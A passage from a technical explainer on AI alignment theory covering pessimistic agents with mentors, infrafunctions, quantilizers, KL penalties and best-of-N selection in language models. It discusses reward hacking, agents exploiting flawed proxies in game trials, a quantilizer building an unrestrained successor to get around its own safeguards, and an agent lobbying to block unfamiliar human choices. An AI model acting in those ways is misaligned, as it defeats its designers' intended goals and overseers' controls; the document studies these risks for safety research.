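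The robust-bandit learners with proven regret bounds are less careful than either, because they act on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. Such a learner would press C even if C had only a 1% chance of being good. In a bandit, this optimism wastes only the rounds needed to refute a false hypothesis, but if there is a trap, it can waste every remaining round.

Kosoy and Pathak's warm-up algorithm would be especially dangerous in a world with traps, because it is designed to try the arms it has too little information about, which a careful agent in such a world would try last.

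### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent to avoid unfamiliar disasters. They modified an earlier agent, by Sunehag and Hutter, that chose the policy with the highest value under any hypothesis in a set. They replaced the maximum over hypotheses with a minimum, in their words "to discourage novelty".

Their agent has a countable list of exact models of the world, including the true one, and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and selects from the top until the selected models have more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value under the selected models is highest. With a β of 0.95, the bird considers both hypotheses about lever C, so it stays with A. With a β of 0.85, the hypothesis that C is good has enough weight by itself, so the bird presses C.

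An agent like this could stay with A forever, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is 0 whatever it does. If the mentor presses C and nothing bad happens, the bird can rule out the hypothesis that C is fatal and start pressing C too.

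Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, but the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let w be the prior weight of the true model. The proof uses a copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens, after which all rewards are zero for ever. Let c be the copy's prior weight divided by w. Until E happens, the two models predict everything equally well, so this ratio never changes. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering the copy, causing E has a worst-case value of 0.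 The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w).

For example, if w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, the agent needs a β of 0.99995 for a 95% guarantee. If the mentor takes all the actions at first, the weight of the true model can grow before the agent takes over. If w grows to 0.5 and c stays at 0.1, a β of 0.9975 is enough for the same guarantee.

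The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. The agent's list of models only has to include the copy, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model below a certain level of complexity. However, the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. Unless the mentor does it first, an agent with a very high β is as unlikely to bring about a cure for a disease as an outbreak of one. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

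In a discussion of the 2020 posts, Cohen noted that the two approaches look very similar. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism is, to a first approximation, "orthogonal to dealing with traps", because it addresses non-realizability, whereas Cohen and Hutter address traps and assume realizability. Cohen agreed that the results are very different, although the two kinds of agent choose actions in a similar way.

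If the true world has no weight in the pessimist's prior, w is zero and the safety theorem gives no protection. Cohen and Hutter can make this unlikely by including an enormous class of models, but then nobody can compute what the agent should do. An infra-Bayesian learner needs only a true partial hypothesis, but its guarantee depends on the learner being able to recover from mistakes. It also has no mentor to defer to when every action looks equally bad in the worst case. Kosoy thought there might be some way to combine the two approaches.

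A merged theorem would need a new argument for at least one step. Cohen and Hutter's proof requires the ratio between the weights of the true model and its copy to stay constant until E happens. Under the infra-Bayesian update, a hypothesis's weight depends on how much the agent still has at stake under it. This amount can differ between a partial hypothesis and a copy in which E ends all reward, even while both fit the observations equally well.

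### What the theory is meant to do for alignment

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda*, a research programme that applies the mathematics of learning to AI alignment. Kosoy and Pathak describe alignment as a situation in which AIs try to act in their users' interests, while all of them have only partial information about the world and about each other's behaviour and goals. If alignment is a learning problem of this kind, a proof that an AI system will behave well has to cover learners whose hypotheses don't include the true world. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step in that direction".

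Kosoy gave Filan two further reasons for working on non-realizability. One is to clear up confusion about what it means for a learning system to operate in a world it can't describe exactly. The other is that the same obstacle appears in several questions about advanced AI. An agent that improves itself has to reason about itself without a perfect self-model, and an agent that builds a more capable successor can't simulate that successor exactly.

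These are good reasons to want such a theory, but they don't show that better learning guarantees would be enough for alignment. An AI system acting in the world could make permanent mistakes, which the infra-Bayesian regret bounds don't cover. According to Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy proved a regret bound in 2019 for an agent with an expert mentor, in an environment where mistakes can be permanent. But that result assumes a finite list of models that includes the true one, so it still requires realizability.

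The standard picture of an agent as something separate from its environment is another obstacle. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that this picture doesn't account for the possibility of something in the world modifying or destroying the agent. It also distorts the agent's idea of which hypotheses are simple. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI system's camera and every pixel goes black. A physicist would find it absurd to theorize that physics works as usual until all the pixels go black and then changes. But an agent that describes the world in terms of its own observations takes this theory seriously, because in those terms it is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics.

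In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel's proposed solution, the agent's hypotheses describe the world from the outside. The agent searches each description for places where its own program is running, and expects to observe whatever inputs the program receives there. A black camera has no special role in physics described this way, so the towel theory becomes very improbable.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, however, relies on hypotheses much like the towel theory. Their proof uses a copy of the true model that behaves normally until E happens and then changes completely. If a better prior made such copies much less probable, c would be smaller, and the agent would need a β even closer to 1 for the same guarantee. An agent with more sensible beliefs about physics could therefore be harder to keep cautious by this method.

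The program by Aryal and colleagues also works only at a small scale, with a finite set of outcomes and a few hypotheses. They list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation as open problems. They are already working on decisions with several steps, which a program must handle before it can face a trap with lasting effects. Even if all of this succeeded, every guarantee would still be stated in terms of the agent's own utility function, which may be wrong.

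## Optimising a proxy that may be wrong

Suppose an agent knows exactly what each of its actions will cause and is unsure only about what the results are worth. The bird that can hear clicks but wants seeds is in this position. Its proxy U is the number of clicks, and the true utility V is the worth of whatever the feeder releases. In 2023 Appel applied the infra-Bayesian mathematics to this kind of uncertainty. The resulting agent doesn't always take the action with the highest proxy score. It sometimes has a reason to choose at random among several good actions instead.

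### Why a utility maximiser never needs to randomise

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a random choice to its best option. The expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the utilities of its options, so it can't be higher than the best of them. If three levers are worth 10, 9 and 1, tossing a coin between the first two is worth 9.5, half a point less than always pressing the first. Appel's *Infrafunctions Proofs* states the general result that a distribution over options is optimal exactly when all its probability is on options that tie for best.

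This is awkward for anyone who wants an AI system to imitate the range of things people do, or to spread its choices over several promising plans. A system with a utility function scores higher on it without the randomness, so a system that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove the randomness.

Uncertainty about utilities can give an agent a reason to randomise, just as uncertainty about the urn did.

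### Infrafunctions

The expected value Σ μ(x) f(x) is linear in each of its two arguments, the distribution μ and the payoff function f. A credal set gives each payoff function its lowest expected value over a set of distributions. We can swap the roles and give each distribution its lowest expected value over a set of payoff functions.

Let S be a set of utility functions, any of which might be the true one. The score of a distribution μ over actions is

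F(μ) = min over V in S of E_μ[V].

An *infrafunction* is a set of this kind, or equivalently the score F it produces. For example, suppose one of two levers releases a seed worth 1, the other releases nothing, and the bird doesn't know which is which. Pressing either lever scores 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose scores 0.5. As with the urn, this assumes that the true utility function doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

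Appel proves that sets and scores correspond one to one. The set has to be closed, convex and *upper-complete*, which means that if it contains V, it also contains every function that is at least as high as V everywhere. The score has to be concave and must satisfy a mild continuity condition, and it may be minus infinity for some distributions. We can recover the set from the score:

S = {V : E_μ[V] ≥ F(μ) for every μ}.

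The harder half of the proof is to show that this formula includes only functions in S. If V is outside S, some weighted sum of a function's values is lower for V than for any member of S. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, we could take a member of S and add a spike where the weight is negative. The result would still be in S, by upper completeness, but a tall enough spike would bring its weighted sum below V's. So we can rescale the weights into a probability distribution μ for which E_μ[V] is less than F(μ), and the formula therefore excludes V.

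Any rule that scores distributions by a concave function therefore amounts to worst-case reasoning about some set of utility functions, even if its designer did not intend this. Ordinary utility functions are the special case in which the score is linear.

### From a limit on the error to a quantilizer

Let ν be a reference distribution over actions, such as how often other birds press each lever. The bird believes that its proxy is accurate on average for these actions:

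Σ ν(a) |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ e.

It believes nothing else about V, and we can leave aside for now how it could come to know ν and e.

In the worst case the proxy never understates an action. Let c(a) = U(a) − V(a) be the amount by which it overstates action a. If the bird chooses its actions from a distribution μ, the expected overstatement is

Σ μ(a) c(a) = Σ ν(a) c(a) × μ(a)/ν(a) ≤ e × (the largest value of μ(a)/ν(a)).

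The overstatement reaches this limit if all the error is on the action with the largest ratio. If we write the largest ratio as 1/q, the bird's guaranteed value is

E_μ[U] − e/q.

For a given q, the bird may make each action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under ν. To get the highest proxy score within this limit, it should give the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, until the probabilities add up to one. This amounts to sampling from ν restricted to the top fraction q by proxy score. An agent that does this is a *quantilizer*. At q = 1 it imitates the reference distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches the best-scoring action with positive probability under ν. If the bird takes an action that has zero probability under ν, it has no guarantee, because the assumption doesn't limit the error there.

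Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she was concerned about utility functions that leave out something the operators care about, such as whether an agent told to make money on the stock market causes a crash. She proved that, for any cost that is never negative, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution. No policy with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. Appel credits Taylor and Kosoy with the result that a quantilizer is the best response to a corrupted utility function. Appel added a general theory that includes this result as one case.

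### Ten levers

Suppose ten levers click 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 times, other birds press them equally often, and e = 0.8. The average error across the ten levers is then at most 0.8, so an adversary can remove a total of up to 8 points, split among the levers in any way. The table shows what the bird can guarantee by choosing with equal probability among its best-scoring levers.

| Levers used | Average proxy score | Largest expected loss | Guaranteed value |
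|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Top 2 | 9.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Top 3 | 9 | 2.67 | 6.33 |
| Top 4 | 8.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Top 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| All 10 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 |

The top lever looks best but has the worst guarantee, because the adversary can concentrate all 8 points on it. Imitating the other birds is much safer, but it ignores most of the information in the clicks. The best choice is to choose uniformly at random from the top four levers, which is a quantilizer with q = 0.4.

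No uneven mixture does better. The adversary can use its 8 points to remove 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 from the top four levers. Each of the four is then worth 6.5, and the other six are worth at most 6, so no policy can earn more than 6.5.

The best fraction depends on how much the bird trusts the clicks. If e were below 0.1, it should press only the top lever, and if e were above 4.5, it should imitate the other birds.

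*Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler method that is almost as good. It draws N actions from the reference distribution and takes the best. No action becomes more than N times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so this method also has a guarantee. With the ten levers, the best choice is N = 3, which guarantees about 5.8.

### Other assumptions about the error

The average error is only one way to measure how far the proxy is from the truth. Appel generalises the result with the *L^p norms*, one for each p from 1 to infinity:

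‖U − V‖_p = (Σ ν(a) |U(a) − V(a)|^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average error. At p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight. At p = ∞ it is the largest error on any action in the support of ν.

Suppose the bird believes only that this norm is at most e. Appel's theorem gives the score of a distribution μ as

F(μ) = E_μ[U] − e · ‖μ/ν‖_r, where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

The penalty is e times the L^r norm of the ratio between the bird's probabilities and the reference probabilities. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to

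ν(a) · max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1)

for some threshold b.

The formula for the score follows from Hölder's inequality, a general version of the step that produced e/q. The derivation of the optimal policy is less complete, and Appel claims only a "physics level of rigor" for it. At the optimum, the bird can't gain by moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another, so every action it uses must have the same marginal value. Setting these values equal and solving gives the formula for the policy.

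For a finite list of actions, we can check the answer with the same argument we used for the top four levers. The adversary's best strategy is to cut every score above b down to b, where b is as low as the error limit allows. The threshold b is therefore also the guaranteed value.

With p = 1 the exponent is zero, so the bird multiplies the probability of every action scoring above the threshold b by the same factor. This is the quantilizer, and in the example b = 6.5. With p = 2 the factor is proportional to the action's score minus b. For the ten levers b is then about 7.79. The top three levers' scores exceed it by 2.21, 1.21 and 0.21, so the bird presses them with probabilities of about 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06. With p = ∞ the bird always presses the top lever, which guarantees 10 − 0.8 = 9.2.

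These guarantees rise with p because the same e is a stronger assumption when p is larger. Consider an action that the reference distribution takes once in 10,000 times. With e = 0.8, the proxy could overstate its value by 8,000 if p = 1, by 80 if p = 2, and by only 0.8 if p = ∞. Setting p = 1 suits a proxy that usually works but may be wildly wrong in a few unusual cases, like clicks from a jammed feeder, while p = ∞ suits one that may be slightly wrong anywhere, like a scale with a small measurement error.

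The next table shows how each policy does if the error is of a different kind from the one it was designed for.

| Policy | Guarantee if p = 1 | Guarantee if p = 2 | Guarantee if p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four levers equally | 6.5 | 7.24 | 7.7 |
| Top three at 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06 | 4.68 | 7.79 | 8.75 |
| Top lever only | 2 | 7.47 | 9.2 |
| All ten equally | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

If the bird quantilizes when it could have assumed p = 2, its guarantee is 0.55 lower than it had to be. If it assumes p = 2 when it should have quantilized, its guarantee is 1.82 lower, which is slightly worse than if it had ignored the clicks. A designer who can't tell which error to expect therefore has a reason to prefer the quantilizer, at least in this example.

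### Softmax and the KL penalty

Appel did not know what sort of uncertainty about utilities would lead to *softmax*, a common rule in which an agent takes action a with a probability proportional to ν(a) · exp(βU(a)). The number β sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) analyses a game that provides an answer. An adversary may subtract any cost C(a) from each action's utility, but it has to pay the agent

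Σ ν(a) · exp(βC(a)).

If the adversary plays optimally, the agent gets its expected utility minus 1/β times the *KL divergence*, plus a constant. The KL divergence is the average of log(μ(a)/ν(a)) over the agent's choices. The softmax policy maximises this total. The payment is the same whichever action the agent takes, so we can add it to the utility of every action. Each permitted choice of C then gives one utility function, and together these functions define an infrafunction.

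The 2014 paper proves that the adversary's best strategy makes U(a) − C(a) the same for every action. Against a quantilizer, the adversary only has to equalise this difference across the actions above the threshold.

A KL penalty assumes that large errors are exponentially rare under the reference distribution. Developers often use this penalty to keep a language model close to the original while training it on human feedback. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that the penalty works when the reward's errors are light-tailed, meaning roughly that very large errors are extremely rare, but doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors.

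To see why, suppose an agent that has been imitating the reference distribution moves 1% of its probability to an action with a reference probability of one in a million. This raises the KL divergence from zero to only about 0.08. But the action is now 10,000 times as likely as before, so with e = 0.8 the quantilizer's score would fall by about 8,000, minus whatever the action adds to the proxy score. If the proxy enormously overstates the action's value, the agent with the KL penalty will get a large gain in proxy score for a very small penalty.

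*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes choosing q from a measured limit on the proxy's error. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter notes that almost any penalty of this kind is optimal for some worst-case problem. Solving such a problem is therefore only weak evidence in favour of a quantilizer. A designer has to identify the errors the proxy is likely to have and pick the penalty that guards against them.

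A designer who knows the distribution of the errors doesn't need to consider the worst case. For example, suppose the top lever has an even chance of being jammed, which would reduce its value from 10 to 2, and the other levers work properly. The top lever is then worth 6 on average and the second is worth 9, so a Bayesian bird would press the second every time. Another commenter made this point about quantilizers in general, and added that the best action can be quite sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution.

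### Geometric averages

Some infrafunctions come from the need to compromise between people rather than from doubts about a proxy. Suppose Ann values option A at 4 and option B at 0, while Ben values A at 0 and B at 1. An agent acting for both has to decide how often to choose A.

If it maximises the ordinary average of their utilities, it always chooses A, and Ben gets nothing. If it maximises the smaller of their expected utilities, it chooses A 20% of the time, which gives each of them 0.8. If it maximises the *geometric average*, which is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, it chooses A half the time. Choosing A with probability x gives a geometric average of √(4x(1 − x)), which is largest at x = ½. Ann then expects 2 and Ben expects 0.5. This is the *Nash bargaining* solution, a standard rule in economics for dividing the gains from an agreement.

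Maximising the geometric average has the advantage that the resulting choice doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities. If we divided all of Ann's numbers by 8, an agent that maximises the ordinary average would switch to B, and one that maximises the smaller utility would choose A two thirds of the time. An agent that maximises the geometric average would still choose A half the time.

Appel proves that the geometric average of any collection of non-negative utility functions is concave in the agent's probabilities, so it is an infrafunction. The same is true of a whole family of averages that runs from the minimum, through the geometric average, to the ordinary one. Appel didn't know which utility functions the geometric average takes the worst case over. For two people, we can find them from the identity

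√(uv) = min over t > 0 of ½(tu + v/t).

Here u and v are Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, and t stretches one scale while shrinking the other. The agent acts as if it were unsure how to convert Ann's units into Ben's and assumed the worst-case rate.

One commenter on Appel's work had reached the same mathematical objects by thinking about bargaining. The commenter interprets a concave score as a capacity for compromise, whereas Appel and Kosoy are more interested in guarantees.

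### When the proxy can also be too low

Appel's assumption limits the sum of the proxy's overestimates and underestimates. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) takes its reference distribution from human demonstrations and makes a weaker assumption, that the true utility falls short of the proxy by at most k on average across them. An action that the proxy underrates can therefore offset one that it overrates.

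Let c be the most by which the proxy can underrate any action. Extending a theorem of Taylor's, Carey shows that a quantilizer guarantees

E_μ[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

When c = 0, this is the earlier guarantee with k in place of e. Suppose instead that c = 1 for the ten levers. If the bird uses only the top four, the adversary can raise each of the other six by 1 point and remove 14 points from the top four instead of 8, so the guarantee drops from 6.5 to 5. The bird should now use the top six levers, which guarantee 5.5. If c is above 3.7, the bird can't do better than imitation, and if c has no limit, only imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

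Carey also considers the reverse case, in which the proxy may underrate an action by any amount but overrate it by at most a fixed amount. Quantilizing is then never the best choice. If the limit is 2, the adversary can take 2 points from every lever the bird uses and balance the average by giving a single unused lever a huge hidden value. Pressing only the top lever guarantees 8, pressing the top four guarantees 6.5, and imitation guarantees 4.7. If the limit were 7, the top lever would guarantee only 3 and imitation would be best.

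Taylor gave a reason to take underrated actions seriously. Ordinary human actions may have large indirect effects, some very good and some very bad, which roughly cancel out across everything people do. A quantilizer that selects a small part of this behaviour could keep most of the harm and lose the benefit. A limit e on the average error would then hold only if e were very large.

### Many decisions in a row

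A quantilizer's guarantee covers a single choice, which could be the choice of a whole plan. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the ratios multiply. Taylor considers two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The reference distribution is uniform, and q is one eighth.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are between 0.875 and 1. Such a pair has probability 1/64 under the reference distribution, so the expected cost could be 64 times as high as before. If the agent quantilizes over pairs of numbers, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the expected cost can be at most 8 times as high. Quantilizing over pairs is safer but earns less in total.

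The difference grows with the number of steps, and an agent that treats a long plan as one choice can't improve much on each step. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this by assuming that the unknown penalty is subtracted from the reward at each step, so the penalties add up over time. Under this assumption, the best policy for a Markov decision process needs to depend only on the current state, as in ordinary optimisation, and a computer can approximate it in polynomial time. A later post, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018), shows that a computer can also find the exact policy in polynomial time.

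Taylor had already described a case where adding up the costs is dangerous. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the reference distribution makes both equally likely. Another computer records each decision as a bit and, after a million bits, runs the result as a program. No single decision is more than twice as likely as under the reference distribution, so if costs add up, the trading program should be at most twice as costly as tossing coins. But its million decisions could spell out the code of a hostile AI system, which coin tosses would practically never do. Quantilizing over whole sequences would make this outcome very unlikely. Taylor asked whether some intermediate assumption would permit step-by-step choices and still rule out such cases.

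### Trials in three games

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey nevertheless tested an approximate version in three computer games, each with a true score and a flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to drive out of a valley as quickly as possible, and the proxy rewards it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward without falling, and the proxy rewards it for leaning forward.
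- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true score subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

Carey ranked recorded human games by their proxy score and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction. For comparison, Carey also trained a network to imitate all the recordings, and trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximise the proxy.

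The agents that maximised the proxy exploited its flaws in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned higher true scores than these agents in every game.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the one that used the top 1% of recordings did much better than the imitator, but those that used larger fractions did only a little better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory would suggest the opposite for Video Pinball, the only game in which the proxy could never be too low, as the guarantee requires. Carey points out that the networks learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer, so the theorem didn't strictly cover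 them.

The trials are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents the worst exploitation of a proxy. They are weaker evidence for quantilizing, because imitation alone gives the same protection and using the proxy clearly improved on imitation only in Hopper.

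## What the proxy guarantee depends on

A quantilizer's guaranteed value, E_μ[U] − e/q, depends on two things the designer has to supply: the limit e on the proxy's average error and the reference distribution ν that defines that average.

### If the error limit is wrong

With the ten levers, a bird that assumes e = 0.8, or 8 points of error in total, chooses among the top four and expects at least 6.5. If the total error is really 20 points, all of it on those four levers, they lose an average of 5 points each and the bird gets 3.5. With the correct limit, it would have chosen among the top six levers, which guarantee 7.5 − 20/6, or about 4.17.

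Overestimating the error does less harm than underestimating it. If the total error is 8 points and the bird assumes 20, it uses the top six levers and gets at least 6.17, which is 0.33 less than the best possible guarantee. In general, a designer who sets e too low overstates the guarantee by the shortfall divided by q, so underestimating the error matters most for the agents that optimise hardest, which have the smallest q.

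*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes estimating the limit from data. The designer sets aside some actions drawn from the reference distribution, asks people what each is really worth, and compares their answers with the proxy. A standard inequality can then turn the measured average error into a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on the average error for new cases from the same distribution. For example, if no error can exceed 10 and 1,000 test actions have an average error of 0.8, the designer can be 95% confident that the true average is below about 1.19.

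The weak point is the assumption that no error can exceed 10. Without it, an average error of 0.8 could come entirely from one action that the proxy overstates by 8,000 and that comes up once in 10,000 times. A test of 1,000 actions would miss that action about 90% of the time, and quantilizing is supposed to protect against such rare, enormous errors. The measured error will also be too low if the same features mislead both the proxy and the people who judge the test actions.

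A designer without spare test data can use a theoretical bound, but such bounds tend to be loose. The post cites one that puts the error of a program for recognising handwritten digits at no more than about 16%, when its true error is about 1.8%. If the bird's limit were also nine times too high, the bird would assume an e of 7.2 instead of 0.8. When e is above 4.5, the bird does best to imitate the other birds, so it would ignore the clicks completely.

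The post's own method replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over what each policy might be worth, and measures error by log loss. If the designer shifts this loss so that it is never negative, its average under the agent's choices is at most 1/q times its average under the reference distribution. The best policy is often still a quantilizer, but it sometimes avoids the actions with the highest estimates because those estimates are too uncertain.

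### What the reference distribution has to contain

The limit e doesn't restrict the proxy's error on actions that have zero probability under ν. Carey points out that this matters for agents with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Every exact angle then has probability zero, so an agent that always picks one exact angle has no guarantee. Such agents include those that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour, the usual way to combine reinforcement learning with imitation.

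Human behaviour is the obvious reference distribution, but a designer only has a model of it. One commenter on quantilizers asked what would happen if the model were very good. It might predict a person's next action almost with certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose from. A worse model would leave more actions to choose from, but some would come from the model's mistakes, and the designer would have little reason to trust the proxy on those.

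A broad reference distribution makes more good actions available, but each of them has a lower probability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this limits what any method can guarantee. They study an agent that selects responses from a language model using a flawed score. Their assumption is a limit ε on the score's root-mean-square error under the model's own distribution, which is Appel's assumption for p = 2. They define the *coverage* of a target policy π* as

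C = the average of π*(y)/ν(y) over responses y drawn from π*.

Despite the name, a high C is bad, because it means that the reference distribution rarely produces what the target policy would choose. If the target is a single response that the model gives once in 100 times, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to come closer to the target's true value than

¼ · ε · √C.

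With ε = 0.01, this unavoidable shortfall is 0.025 for a response the model gives once in 100 times, and 0.25 for one it gives once in 10,000 times. More computing power doesn't reduce it, because the missing information is about what the responses are really worth.

### When to optimise or imitate instead

Carey's proofs show why either imitation or taking the top-scoring action has a better guarantee than quantilizing when the proxy can underrate actions without limit.

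Suppose first that the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, and the designer limits only the average amount by which true utility falls short of it. Any policy other than imitation takes some action more often than the reference distribution does, and another less often. For example, a bird might press the top lever 11% of the time instead of 10%, and the bottom lever 9% of the time instead of 10%. An adversary can subtract a million points from the top lever and add a million to the bottom one. The average shortfall under the reference distribution doesn't change, but the bird loses 20,000 points on average.

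If the proxy can instead overrate an action by at most 2 points, pressing the top lever guarantees 8 and imitation 4.7, as before. A bird that tosses a coin to choose between these policies guarantees their average, 6.35. Carey's proof extends this to every policy by splitting the policy into a part that imitates and a part that doesn't. The policy's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of those of imitation and the top action, so it can't exceed the better of them.

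The task determines which limits are realistic. Taylor's worry about large indirect effects makes any limit hard to justify for a general-purpose system acting freely in the world, so only imitation has a guarantee there. For a narrow task, such as solving a mathematical problem, a designer might reasonably claim that no answer is much better than its score. Quantilizing could then be the right choice if doing somewhat better than people is enough.

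The Bayesian alternative is to maximise expected utility. According to *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from AI Safety Camp, this is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function, but the result is sometimes very sensitive to the prior. Suppose the top lever is worth 10, a jam would subtract 1,000 from that, and the second lever is reliably worth 9. The bird should press the top lever only if the chance of a jam is below 1 in 1,000. If the bird puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 100, it will press the top lever and get 0 on average instead of 9. The Bayesian method therefore works only if the designer can estimate small probabilities accurately.

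### Keeping the same goals after an observation

A guarantee is of little use if the agent later stops quantilizing, even if e and ν are right at the start. Appel's main claim for infrafunctions is that they remove the incentive to stop.

Appel supports this with a theorem about dynamic consistency. Suppose the agent knows its environment, has a set S of possible utility functions, and observes a history h. The update changes each V in S in three steps:

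1. It keeps only V's values for futures that continue from h.
2. It multiplies them by the probability of reaching h.
3. It adds a constant, which is the value that V assigns to the agent's behaviour in the branches where h doesn't happen, weighted by their probabilities.

The agent then maximises the worst case over the updated functions. Appel proves that the resulting plan scores at least as well under the original infrafunction as any plan the agent would get by switching to a different infrafunction or utility function after h. The constant serves the same purpose as the one in an a-measure.

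For example, suppose a bird doesn't know whether seeds or berries are worth having. A fair coin is tossed. After tails the bird gets a seed, and after heads it can press one lever for a seed or another for a berry. If it always chooses the berry after heads, it is guaranteed a 0.5 chance of getting the valuable food, whichever that is. If it ignored the tails branch, it would toss a coin between the two levers. Its guarantee would then be only 0.25, because that would be its overall chance of getting a berry.

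The right choice after heads therefore depends on what happens after tails. If tails had brought a berry, the bird should have pressed the lever for a seed. The agent has to remember how well each possible utility function does in branches it will never visit, and it can neglect the functions that do well there. As with beliefs, this is demanding for an agent with limited memory.

### Building an unrestrained successor

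A commenter on Appel's work liked infrafunctions but argued that the theorem leaves out the hardest part of *reflective stability*. The term usually means that an agent wouldn't want to change its own way of reasoning, but the commenter meant more specifically that the agent should almost never follow a plan that gets around its own safeguards. A quantilizer could keep its infrafunction unchanged and still build a second agent that maximises the proxy without restraint.

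The commenter thinks the error limit is mostly what prevents this. Suppose that building such a successor has a proxy score of 100 and a true value of −1,000. If it had a 1% probability under the reference distribution, it would add 11 to the average error. A designer who really knows that e is 0.8 therefore knows that its probability is below 1 in 1,300. An ordinary quantilizer is then fairly safe even without the theory of infrafunctions. If the designer has merely assumed that e is 0.8, the theorem about updating gives no protection.

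The assumption could easily be false for a broad reference distribution. For many difficult tasks, a good way to get a high score is to build something that optimises for that score, so such plans will tend to rank near the top. If they make up 0.5% of the reference distribution and all rank in the top 1%, an agent with q = 0.01 will choose such a plan half the time.

Another commenter had imagined a narrower reference distribution of what people do through a particular interface. People aren't quantilizers, so they can't reprogram themselves to stop quantilizing, and that action wouldn't be in the distribution. But people do build software, so creating a successor could be in it. The first commenter doubted that anyone could know such a distribution was safe without running it many times, including its dangerous actions, and thought a very narrow one would make the agent less capable. *Soft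 optimization makes the value target bigger* also concedes that a quantilizer may build a maximiser. It tentatively suggests an extra penalty for plans that give the agent much more power than a quantilizer should have.

The first commenter did see a use for infrafunctions. A designer could draw simple boundaries around familiar situations and include in S utility functions that drop sharply outside those boundaries. An agent that considers consequences would then predict that an unrestrained successor is likely to lead to unfamiliar situations, and would avoid building it.

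This works only if the agent judges whole histories and not just its own actions. But judging whole histories gives the agent a reason to stop people from taking the world somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will adopt a new technology, that familiar worlds have a value of 0.8, and that the worst case with the technology has a value of 0. If the agent does nothing, its guaranteed value is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it can prevent the change by ordinary means, such as lobbying, its guaranteed value rises to 0.8. The technology might be excellent, but the calculation uses only its worst case. An agent that judges only its own policies has no such incentive, but it also has less reason to worry about what its successors will do. The commenter thought the disadvantage was probably unavoidable.

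### Selecting responses from language models

The most relevant experiments use language models. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict how good a response is. This approximates a quantilizer, with the first model's ordinary responses as the reference distribution and the reward model as the proxy. As N grows, the quality of the chosen response often rises and then falls, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

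*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways the true reward can change as selection becomes stronger. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Under the paper's assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once, so the best selection strength is fairly easy to search for, though the search still needs some information about the true reward.

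Huang and colleagues show how the first two effects combine. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + ε√N.

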